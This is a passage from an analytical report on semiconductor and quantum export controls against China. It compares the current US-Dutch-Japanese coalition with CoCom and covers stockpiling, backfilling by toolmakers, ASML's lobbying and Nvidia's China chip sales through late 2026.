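| Japan | July 2023 and 2024 | Chipmaking machines, then quantum computers and technology for the newest transistors |
| Britain | April 2024 | Quantum computers, chips that run at very low temperatures, technology for the newest transistors |
| United States | September 2024 | Quantum computers, chipmaking machines, technology for the newest transistors, metal 3D printing |
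| European Union | November 2025 | Quantum technology, chipmaking machines, advanced chips |

Several of these governments control quantum computers starting at 34 qubits (the quantum counterpart of an ordinary computer's bits). They are unlikely to have chosen that number independently, which suggests that they were working from one draft.

The American rule of September 2024 encourages other countries to adopt equivalent controls by letting exporters send these items without individual licences to countries that have done so. Washington had used a similar incentive in 2022, and no Wassenaar member could veto either scheme. That year it applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims control over foreign goods made with American technology, to exports to Russia and Belarus. It exempted countries that promised substantially similar controls, and Casey counts 37 that soon did.

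EU governments first acted separately, using a power to control items for public security reasons. This left gaps because a French control did not bind a German exporter. In 2025 the European Commission added the blocked entries to the list that applies in all member states. In *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain*, a column on the website of the Japanese company TIMEWELL, Hamamoto calls the new entries the "500 series" and describes all these measures as workarounds.

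SIPRI reports that a growing number of states adopted the controls Russia had blocked at Wassenaar in their own national lists in 2025, but that nobody seriously tried to dismantle Wassenaar or similar bodies. Governments seem to want to keep the Wassenaar list for items such as parachutes and lasers, and to use national lists for the technologies that Russia won't let them add to it.

American chip controls go further than this shared set. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a November 2026 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. None of the five belongs to Wassenaar. The department threatened countries that tolerate evasion with trade penalties, which the United States can impose on its own.

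The 2022 controls on Russia show how far friendly governments can differ even when they agree on the target. A study that Casey cites found that the EU and the United States both restricted about half of the product categories that either had restricted. The EU alone restricted another 31%, and the United States alone restricted 19%. The national measures on quantum computers and chips are more alike in wording, but they do not restore CoCom's veto, and each government still decides for itself how to treat an order from China.

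### Decay or a vanished threat?

Two rival accounts explain why CoCom ended. According to one, exceptions, secret sales and resentment of the United States had badly weakened it, and the end of the Cold War gave its members an excuse to stop. According to the other, CoCom worked well enough while its members feared the Soviet Union and ended when they no longer did.

The timing suggests that CoCom ended because the Soviet military threat faded. If internal decay had been enough, CoCom should have failed in the late 1970s, when exceptions were common, or in 1987, when its members learned that Toshiba Machine had broken the embargo. Instead they tightened their laws. Mastanduno's 1992 history found little reason for Western Europe to stay interested in the embargo without a direct military threat, and the members agreed to end it the following year.

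But the loss of the Soviet threat can't explain why CoCom ended while NATO survived. The difference may be that CoCom, which existed to restrict exports, still cost its members sales after the danger had passed. NATO did not stop a German company from selling telephone exchanges in Warsaw.

CoCom closed when it did because the Soviet threat had ended, but forty years of grievances among its members were much of the reason its successor was so much weaker. The members still wanted some controls, because the Gulf War had shown how far Iraq had got with imported technology. Raanan proposed in 1991 that CoCom turn its tested methods against such regimes, and CoCom had already begun to move in that direction. The members could have kept the veto and aimed the controls at these regimes, but they refused. Paul Freedenberg, a former Commerce Department official, told Congress that CoCom's successor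 would have nowhere near the same discipline because the allies resented American domination of CoCom.

Lipson gave more weight to shared norms than to either. He hoped that regular contact between export-control officials would teach former target countries to restrain their own sales. Russia's conduct is strong evidence against this, since nearly thirty years of membership did not stop it from using the consensus rule against the other members.

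The two accounts seem to predict opposite things for a coalition whose target is growing stronger. If fear holds a coalition together, allies should draw closer as China's power grows. But CoCom's members cut their list in 1990 while the Soviet arsenal was still enormous, and governments tightened controls most sharply after the attacks on Korea in 1950, Afghanistan in 1979 and Ukraine in 2022. So if China grows stronger without attacking anyone, that may do little to unite the coalition. An attack on Taiwan probably would, but by then the chips and machines already sold would be in Chinese data centres and factories.

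If decay is the stronger force, the target's economic growth makes it worse, because a richer target is a better customer. In the model of the temptation to sell, growth raises both the profit from a sale and the harm it does, and the balance between them differs from member to member. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the United States has more at stake than its partners in the military competition with China, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade with China. As China grows, Washington's reasons for a strict embargo and its partners' reasons for a loose one could both grow stronger.

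Neither account allows for the leading state changing its policy. SIPRI found that Western arms embargoes on Russia became less coordinated during 2025 because American policy had changed, although the war in Ukraine continued.

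## How was the present coalition on chips and chipmaking tools built?

In 1948 the United States restricted its own exports and then asked its allies to do the same. It took the same approach in October 2022, but this time it did not lead to a committee. The present coalition is a group of governments that each wrote their own national rules, at different times. Three of them, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, started from an understanding that they have never published.

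### The American rules of October 2022

The rules of 7 October 2022 banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China and tried to keep Chinese companies from making such chips themselves. To do the second, officials had to define which chips counted as advanced. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from early 2023, gives the thresholds: logic chips of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, DRAM made at 18 nanometres or less, and storage chips (NAND) with at least 128 layers. The nanometre figure labels a manufacturing generation, and a smaller number means a newer one.

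Officials then put 11 types of chipmaking machine on the control list. These machines were useful only for advanced chips, and no foreign company made a substitute. Washington adopted a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers, meaning it would refuse nearly every application. Many other machines can make both old and new chips, so whether they needed a licence depended on the factory. SMIC could keep buying them for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre ones. The same rules covered spare parts.

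American people and companies also needed a licence to help a Chinese fab make advanced chips, even if all the equipment was foreign. The rules were less strict for foreign-owned factories in China, and South Korean and Taiwanese firms soon received one-year waivers.

### The understanding of January 2023

Washington consulted its allies before imposing controls in October 2022, but it acted alone. According to CSIS, Washington was in a hurry because Chinese chipmakers expected controls and were buying machines as fast as they could. It also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it wouldn't bear itself.

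The danger was that Dutch and Japanese firms would replace American sellers in China, which is known as backfilling. These firms had found it unprofitable to compete in the types of machine that American firms dominated, but sales to China without American competition might have covered the cost of the research. CSIS thought that China could have restored its supply in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help, but would probably have needed decades alone. The estimate of decades now looks too long, given how far Chinese etching and deposition tools have come.

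Swanson (2023) reported that the Netherlands and Japan agreed on 27 January 2023, after talks in Washington, to join the United States in curbing China's access to chipmaking tools. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the two countries planned no public announcement and might need months to write the restrictions into law. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details were still open. CSIS attributed the silence to a hope that China would be less likely to retaliate. Its sources confirmed that the two countries had committed to restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China and not to fill the gap left by American suppliers.

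Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate the following month that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese fabs make advanced chips. He said neither government would restrict named Chinese companies, as the American Entity List does, or supplies to Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

### What each government controls

Japan's trade ministry, METI, issued its rules on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) breaks down the 23 items: 11 for depositing films, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The rules are worded neutrally, and the trade minister said he did not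 have one particular country in mind. But Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that exports to China would need individual approval, while 42 countries and territories, including Taiwan and South Korea, would get a simpler procedure. The legal basis was the trade law that Japan had tightened after the Toshiba Machine scandal.

The Netherlands had stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, reportedly after American officials showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence. It announced wider controls on 8 March 2023, published them on 30 June and brought them into force on 1 September (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). They covered immersion DUV machines from ASML's NXT:2000i model upwards. The government called the policy "country-neutral".

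Washington widened its rules on 17 October 2023, partly because Nvidia had been selling China slightly slower chips that trained AI models almost as well as the banned ones. The new rules tightened the chip criteria, covered Chinese companies' operations abroad, required licenses for exports to more than 40 other countries, and added 12 types of chipmaking machine, according to Asia Business Daily's *Additional US AI Semiconductor Export Controls Have Limited Impact on Korean Companies*. They also restricted shipments of some of ASML's mid-range immersion machines to a small number of advanced fabs, as ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) confirmed.

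The Dutch government responded by adding those machines, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, to its own list from 7 September 2024. ASML then had to apply for export licenses to the Dutch government rather than the American one, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch regained control over their own exports by adopting a restriction at least as broad as the US restriction. They still judge each application separately, and the government said in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that the measure was "not an export ban".

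The third round of American controls, on 2 December 2024, added 24 types of machine and three kinds of software, according to Asia Business Daily's *'US Export Control Emergency' Semiconductor Equipment Industry*. It also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time. The threshold was a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of chip, which Asia Business Daily reported was low enough to cover all the HBM then in production. Washington also applied the new controls to foreign-made goods, but exempted countries that had equivalent rules.

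The Dutch followed on 1 April 2025 with controls on machines that inspect chips for defects of 21 nanometres and below, according to van Gerven's *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (2025). On 28 May, Japan added another 21 semiconductor and quantum items to its controls and required licences for exports to all destinations, according to Hamamoto's *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing* (2026). TIMEWELL reports that in February 2026 Japan also added equipment containing FPGAs, which are chips that a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture.

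South Korea moved more slowly. In September 2024 a senior American official urged it to supply HBM to the United States and its allies instead of China, and to join the controls on chipmaking machines, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. South Korea had no equivalent rules by December, so the American rules applied directly to Korean memory and machines. Global Trade Alert's *Republic of Korea* records 21 additions to the Korean dual-use list on 28 February 2025. CSIS's March 2025 study of allied law still did not count South Korea among the countries restricting advanced chip technology outside the multilateral bodies. According to the Korean law firm BKL (2026), the government proposed another update for September 2026 to reflect what those bodies had agreed.

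The table sets out the main rules. For Germany, South Korea and Taiwan it gives the position that CSIS found in March 2025.

| | Main controls | Left out | China named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chips, HBM, listed machines, and American equipment or help for advanced fabs | Most machines for fabs that make only older chips | Yes |
| Netherlands | EUV, immersion DUV from the NXT:1970i upwards, some inspection machines, and parts and software for all of these | Older DUV machines, engineers' labour | No |
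| Japan | 23 types of machine, then electron microscopes, technology for the newest transistors, and 21 further items | Engineers' labour, machines below the thresholds | No |
| Germany | Some inspection and etching machines, from July 2024 | Optical parts that Washington asked it to block | No |
| South Korea | Items on the multilateral lists | Its own HBM and chipmaking machines, which American rules cover | No |
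| Taiwan | 12 categories of wafer-making equipment, when sold to China | Engineers' labour, though other laws restrict it | Yes |

Servicing is the largest gap in the controls on machines that China already owns. In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry clarified that ASML needs a licence to send spare parts and software updates for controlled machines, but indicated that it planned no further limits on servicing, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024). The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would forbid ASML to service machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

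### Stockpiling between the rules

Japan's first rules took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch rules 329 days after. During those months, Chinese fabs could still buy the Japanese and Dutch machines they knew they would probably lose.

China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022 and $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, a rise of 72%, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS. Most of the 2023 imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. June and July 2023 were the last two months before Japan's rules took effect, so the rush to buy was probably near its peak. The totals combine machines that the allies were about to restrict with older ones, which Chinese companies were buying in quantity to make ordinary chips. The $2.1 billion increase therefore probably includes some stockpiled advanced equipment,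 but the totals don't show how much.

The delay for lithography lasted longer than the start date of the Dutch rule suggests. The rule required a licence from September 2023, but ASML told Chinese customers not to expect its best DUV machines after 1 January 2024, almost 15 months after the American announcement. Just before that deadline, the Dutch government partly revoked one of ASML's licences, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

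Coordination has improved since. After the American rules of December 2024, the Dutch took 120 days to bring their own into force and Japan took 177. But both governments announced their plans in January 2025, which gave buyers 76 days to order Dutch inspection machines and 131 days to order Japanese equipment before the rules took effect. CoCom's members also took weeks to put a change into effect, but they agreed on the text first, and no member's exporters had to stop months before the others did.

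The delay does lasting harm because a fab can use a lithography machine for many years if it can get parts and repairs. An early gap in the sales rules therefore makes the later gap in the servicing rules more valuable to China.

### Which legal powers the allies lack

A government can require an export licence because an item is on a control list. It can also require one because of who the buyer is (an end-user control), because of what the buyer will do with the item (an end-use control), or for help that its citizens give (a services control). In March 2025 CSIS compared the laws of the European Union, the Netherlands and four other major allied suppliers.

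 The table gives its findings, with the United States for comparison.

| | Control by end user | Control by end use | Control of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Entity List | Includes making advanced chips in China | Includes help with advanced chips in China |
| EU, Netherlands, Germany | None, except through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, surveillance | Weapons-related only |
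| Japan | List of buyers with weapons links | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| South Korea | People and firms under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Taiwan | Its own entity list | Weapons of mass destruction | None in export law |

All of these governments except the EU could already add items to their own lists. South Korea gained this power only in August 2024, when it changed its law to allow controls that a smaller group of countries had agreed on. The missing powers matter most for items that aren't listed. A Dutch official can refuse to license a listed machine for a supplier to Huawei, but cannot require a licence for an unlisted machine on the grounds that the buyer supplies Huawei. The official also cannot allow an unlisted machine for a 28-nanometre plant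 but block it for a 14-nanometre one, as the American rules do.

Japan went further on 9 October 2025. Exporters of unlisted goods, such as integrated circuits, now need a licence if they conclude that there is a significant risk the goods will be used in conventional weapons, according to Baker McKenzie's *Updates regarding export controls and sanctions against the Russian Federation etc*. On the same day Japan added 87 names to its list of foreign buyers that call for caution, bringing the total to 835, according to MLex's *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns* (2025). The licence requirement still depends on a weapons risk, so it may not cover exports to a fab that makes chips for commercial AI.

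None of the allies has an equivalent of the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, and a dispute between two of them shows why that matters. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, which was legal and defeated the purpose of the licences.

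CSIS distinguishes legal authority from capacity (staff, money and equipment) and from will. The EU is short of capacity, as it does not process licence applications or investigate or prosecute anyone. It can make member states require a licence, but they can then approve every application. Taiwan has an entity list and strict rules on where its chip engineers may travel, yet TSMC made chips for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, which passed them to Huawei. Another Chinese firm, Bitmain, hired Taiwanese engineers who did not have to leave Taiwan. The United States spends far more on enforcement than its allies, but even its licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012 while the budget has stayed nearly flat.

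The allies' lack of political will seems to be a larger obstacle than their lack of legal powers. The American ban on helping Chinese fabs rests on a claim that such help could support weapons of mass destruction. The allies have similar powers over weapons but do not accept that advanced chips fall under them, which CSIS calls a political choice. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine they used existing laws for measures they had previously thought would need new ones. Germany was reluctant in 2024 when Washington asked it to stop Zeiss, which makes optics for ASML's machines, from sending components to China. Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* reports that a South Korean state institute saw the Dutch and Japanese controls as a possible opportunity for Korean firms, which is close to an official forecast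 of backfilling.

### Conditions then and now

Supply is more concentrated than it ever was under CoCom. Dutch and Japanese firms together had over 99% of the market for the main lithography machines in 2019, so Washington had to persuade only two governments, while CoCom needed the agreement of more than a dozen. No country outside the coalition sells a comparable machine, whereas Switzerland was an outside supplier in CoCom's time. According to DIGITIMES, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supplied over 60% of China's imported chipmaking equipment in the years before the controls.

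Concentration also has a drawback. In the model of the temptation to sell, a government hesitates partly because the others will start selling too and take most of the trade. The only country that makes EUV machines has no such rivals, so it has a reason to abstain only if it fears the harm from the sale itself or a penalty from its allies.

Allied governments are less afraid of China than CoCom's members were of the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now* calls the danger they face "more diffuse". A Dutch defence ministry memo of October 2020 warned that selling advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would face advanced weapons. But in April 2023 the Dutch intelligence service named China as the greatest threat to economic security, through takeovers, spying and illegal exports. Former American officials have said that allied governments "do not see the national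 or common security justification" for the controls.

The allies also have much more trade to lose than CoCom's members did. Commerce with the Warsaw Pact was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas about half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment in the first three quarters of 2024 went to China. Roughly 60% of South Korea's chip exports in 2022, worth $66 billion, also went there, though some of those chips went into products that companies such as Apple assemble in China. Koh (2026), in *Annual Consultation Report Korea 2025*, a study for the regional economic monitor AMRO, estimates that Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory plants in China make 30–40% of each firm's output. The Japanese and South Korean figures are shares of one industry and the CoCom figure is a share of all trade, so the comparison exaggerates the difference for whole economies, but not for the firms that lobby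 against the controls.

China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not, because the Soviet Union traded so little with CoCom's members. On 3 December 2024, the day after the third round of American controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, its first mineral controls against the whole country. Within a week it also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia. Its new export regulation lets it claim control over foreign products made with Chinese technology, much as the American rule does for products made with American technology.

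These measures fell on the United States rather than on its partners. China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that Dutch alignment with Washington would have consequences, but there is little evidence that China has punished an ally specifically for chip controls. In June 2026 China banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities and put 20 more on a watch list, and China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) gave Japan's "re-militarization" and nuclear ambitions as the reason. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reported that in September China restricted purchases of a Japanese chipmaking chemical. Fear of retaliation has had a clearer effect on the coalition than retaliation itself. It helped keep the 2023 understanding secret, and CSIS gives two good reasons for allies not to name China in their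 rules, fear of retaliation and lost sales.

The coalition has no standing committee like CoCom's. The nearest new body is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Netherlands up in Washington on 23 June 2026 and used the same trip to lobby against the MATCH Act.

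## How do toolmakers and chip firms press on the coalition?

In 2024 Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. That was 66% more than in 2022, when Washington's main controls began, and nearly 39% of the five firms' total sales. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* adds that none of these sales broke the law.

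### What China is worth to the toolmakers

The table gives China's share of each firm's revenue. The 2024 figures come from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), which summarises a congressional inquiry, and the 2022 figures from the firms' annual reports. Small differences mean little because the firms' financial years end in different months (Tokyo Electron's ended in March 2023).

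| Firm | Country | 2022 | 2024 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | 14% | 36% | 22 |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | about 25% | 44% | about 19 |
| KLA | United States | 29% | 41% | 12 |
| Lam Research | United States | 31% | 42% | 11 |
| Applied Materials | United States | 28% | 36% | 8 |
| All five together | | about 26% | 39% | about 13 |

State-owned companies account for all of the growth. Their equipment purchases from the five firms rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024, while sales to everyone else in China fell from about $13 billion to about $12 billion. Beijing's industrial policy was therefore driving the boom, which could end for political as well as commercial reasons.

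ASML told investors in October 2025 that the boom was ending. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, described "a very high cycle in China" and expected "more reasonable business" in 2026, according to the Taipei Times (2025). ASML now expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales. The next table converts the shares into euros, using the totals in ASML's *Annual Report 2025* and the latest forecast from Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026).

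| Year | ASML's total sales (€ billion) | China's share | Sales to China (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28.3 | 36% | 10.2 |
| 2025 | 32.7 | about 30% | about 9.8 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 44 to 45 | about 20% | about 8.9 |

China's share of ASML's revenue is falling much faster than its orders, because the AI boom has raised ASML's sales outside China by more than half in two years. ASML's forecast of that share could also prove too low. In July 2025 the company expected China to provide around 25% of that year's revenue, according to Caixin Global (2026), but the result was about 30%.

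The American firms also expect less revenue from China. Lam told investors in October 2025 that it expected China's share of its revenue to fall below 30% in 2026. The same month, Applied Materials estimated that a new American rule would cost it about $600 million in its 2026 financial year. The rule extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed firms, but in November Washington suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing. Applied, Lam and KLA still earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34% that year, so the firms presumably shipped much of the equipment from plants in other countries.

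### Did Dutch and Japanese firms backfill American sales?

Allied firms' business in China grew faster than American firms' did, as expected if they were backfilling. But most of ASML's growth can't be backfilling, because no American company makes the lithography machines it sells. Stockpiling is a better explanation. China's share of ASML's business reached 46% in the third quarter of 2023, when the Dutch controls were just coming into force, and the congressional inquiry found that China seemed to be hoarding machines just below the restricted level.

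Tokyo Electron is the better test, since it competes directly with Lam and Applied. China's share of Lam's revenue grew by about a third between 2022 and 2024. If China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue had grown at the same rate, it would have reached about 34%, but it reached 44%. Some of those ten extra points may be business that American firms had to refuse, but some probably reflect Tokyo Electron's dominance in machines that coat wafers before lithography and develop them afterwards, because a fab that stockpiles ASML's scanners needs more of those machines too.

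The strongest evidence is sales to individual customers. Non-American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies under American restrictions grew by nearly 50% from 2022 to 2024, while the share of American toolmakers' revenue from those companies fell, according to California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*. The full report, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, concludes that the controls let non-American firms sell restricted companies billions of dollars of equipment a year that American firms could not sell them.

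Allied firms did backfill, mainly by selling to customers that Washington had named and its allies had not. But backfilling had a smaller effect than the overall boom in sales to China. All three American firms became more dependent on China during these years, and the five firms' total sales there grew faster than the allied firms' sales to restricted companies.

### Why the firms want different rules

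An American toolmaker already loses orders from restricted customers, so it gains if the Dutch and Japanese governments put the same restrictions on its rivals. A wider ban, though, would cost it some of its remaining $19 billion.

The MATCH Act, a bill that would press allies to adopt American controls on tools, has changed in a way that suits this position. The original version would have banned two kinds of machine from all of China: immersion DUV scanners and cryogenic etchers, which cut deep, narrow holes in very cold wafers. Lam, an American firm, and Japan's Tokyo Electron dominate cryogenic etching. The sponsors dropped the etchers in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that existing rules already keep them out of advanced fabs. The country-wide ban would now cover just immersion scanners, which only ASML and Japan's Nikon make. Whoever asked for the change, the ban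 would no longer affect any American product.

ASML's position is harder to judge. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of the servicing revenue at risk as $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and puts the total at risk at up to $9 billion, most of what ASML expects to sell in China. But ASML can't make enough machines for its other customers, so it could sell them some of the machines it withheld from China. Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that the company planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, but its managers still expect demand to exceed supply in both years.

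ASML probably could not resell all the DUV machines meant for China, because advanced fabs are mainly short of EUV machines. According to ASML's annual report, demand for DUV machines outside China was weak in 2025, and stronger Chinese orders made up the difference. ASML would therefore permanently lose some part of the $9 billion, depending on how many extra DUV scanners the AI boom needs.

Beijing puts opposing pressure on the same companies. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign firms that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. If ASML stopped servicing a Chinese customer's machines to comply with American law, it could be violating Chinese law.

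### Does refusing to sell speed up Chinese lithography?

ASML's main public argument is that restrictions are self-defeating. In October 2026, Dassen told reporters that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times* that cites Reuters.

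The argument is roughly that a Chinese fab that can buy an ASML scanner has little reason to risk its production on an unproven domestic one. The domestic maker therefore lacks the customers who would give it the income and production experience it needs to improve. A ban would force fabs to buy Chinese machines despite their faults and give the state more reason to fund them. In time the Chinese machines would work and China would no longer need ASML. The coalition would lose its best choke point, and ASML would lose the revenue that paid for its research.

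Chinese etching and deposition tools are roughly good enough for advanced chips, but the evidence for Chinese lithography is much weaker. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that nobody had confirmed production use of the most advanced immersion scanner from SMEE, the leading Chinese maker. Rumours of a Chinese DUV breakthrough in July 2026 sent equipment shares down sharply, but the fall is stronger evidence of investors' nervousness than of the machine's capabilities. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made with foreign DUV scanners. Chinese engineers expose each wafer several times to get finer patterns, which raises costs and causes more chips to fail.

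The day after Dassen's warning, Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, saw no competitive threat from Chinese lithography firms because they had made no significant progress and lacked drive. Both statements can be true, even though ASML seems to be giving lawmakers one message and shareholders another. If Chinese firms lack drive because their customers can still buy from ASML, a ban might motivate them.

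John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, replies that China will build its own machines whatever ASML does, and will use the ones it has bought to push ASML out of the market. The timing supports him on China's intentions, since his committee traces the policy of self-reliance to the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, four years before the Netherlands blocked the first EUV sale. It doesn't show how fast China would have moved without the controls. Refusing new sales would also leave in place the more than 300 DUV scanners that Chinese fabs are thought to run, which engineers could take apart and copy.

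Even if ASML is right that a ban would speed up China's own toolmaking, the ban might still be worthwhile. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that China would have a good DUV scanner of its own in ten years if ASML keeps selling and in six if it stops. A ban would then deprive Chinese fabs of new machines for six years, but the coalition could no longer use DUV scanners as leverage in the last four of the ten. Losing those four years matters only if the coalition would have used its choke point then, for example in a crisis over Taiwan. The ban is the better choice for someone who thinks the next few years of AI development matter most, but ASML's argument is strong for someone who wants to keep leverage in reserve for a treaty.

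### Waivers for foreign-owned plants in China

Washington has eased its rules for firms whose governments' cooperation it needs. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes memory in Wuxi and Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. The American controls of October 2022 would have stopped all three from equipping these plants with American machines, so the Commerce Department gave them one-year waivers. In October 2023 it made the South Korean firms' waivers open-ended by adding their plants to a list of approved buyers that need no individual licences. It added TSMC's plant in 2024.

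In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would end these arrangements on 31 December. It said it would license what the two South Korean firms' plants needed to keep running, but nothing to expand or upgrade them. As the deadline arrived, it granted those firms and TSMC approvals for 2026 only.

Like CoCom's exceptions, the waivers let an ally's firms tolerate a rule that would otherwise have ruined a large investment. But CoCom's members had to agree to an exception, whereas a single American department grants these waivers and can let them lapse. The yearly renewals give Washington recurring leverage over Seoul and Taipei. The waivers also help American toolmakers, which can keep selling to plants they might otherwise have lost to Japanese suppliers.

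### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China that fall just below the American limit. After Washington lowered the limit in October 2023, Nvidia's next such chip was the H20. The administration changed its treatment of that chip and its successor several times in under two years.

| Date | American decision | What Washington sought or received |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Denial |
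| July 2025 | Promises to license the H20 | Chinese rare-earth magnets, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| August 2025 | Lets Nvidia and its rival AMD resume sales | 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers | 25% of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Moves the H200 to case-by-case licensing | Conditions that include protecting supply for American buyers |

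The H200 has more than six times the H20's peak computing speed, so the December decision went much further than the August one. Before 2025, Washington justified the limits almost entirely by the chips' military and strategic danger. Since then, it has treated permission to sell them as something to trade for minerals and money. In the earlier model of the temptation to sell, a government benefits from a forbidden sale only through its firms. A 25% fee also gives the government a direct share of the profit.

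Few chips may have shipped as a result. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the summer of 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the latest quarter. H200 sales could still be licensed case by case. Blackwell, the next generation, was not on offer, and Congress was close to passing a law banning its sale to China for at least 18 months.

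### Nvidia's lobbying and the hearings of late 2026

Congress had already tried once to restrict these sales, through the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of that year's defence bill, which members use to carry other measures because Congress passes it every year. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who backed the act, said Nvidia spent $5 million opposing it.

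Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the next defence bill, Mills reported in September 2026 in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Nvidia's trade association had called one measure, which would require chips to report their location, "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's own staff had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

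The politics changed in November, when news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Reuters said in *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) that the allegations made three chip measures more likely to enter the defence bill. Nvidia removed Jensen Huang and then reinstated him.

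On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He told the chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

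Jensen Huang denied that Nvidia had broken the rules. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so, and that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information. His claims about chip sales concern what he and the company believed, so they could be true even if large numbers of chips reached China. A seller earns the same from a chip whether or not the buyer passes it on, so it has little commercial reason to investigate.

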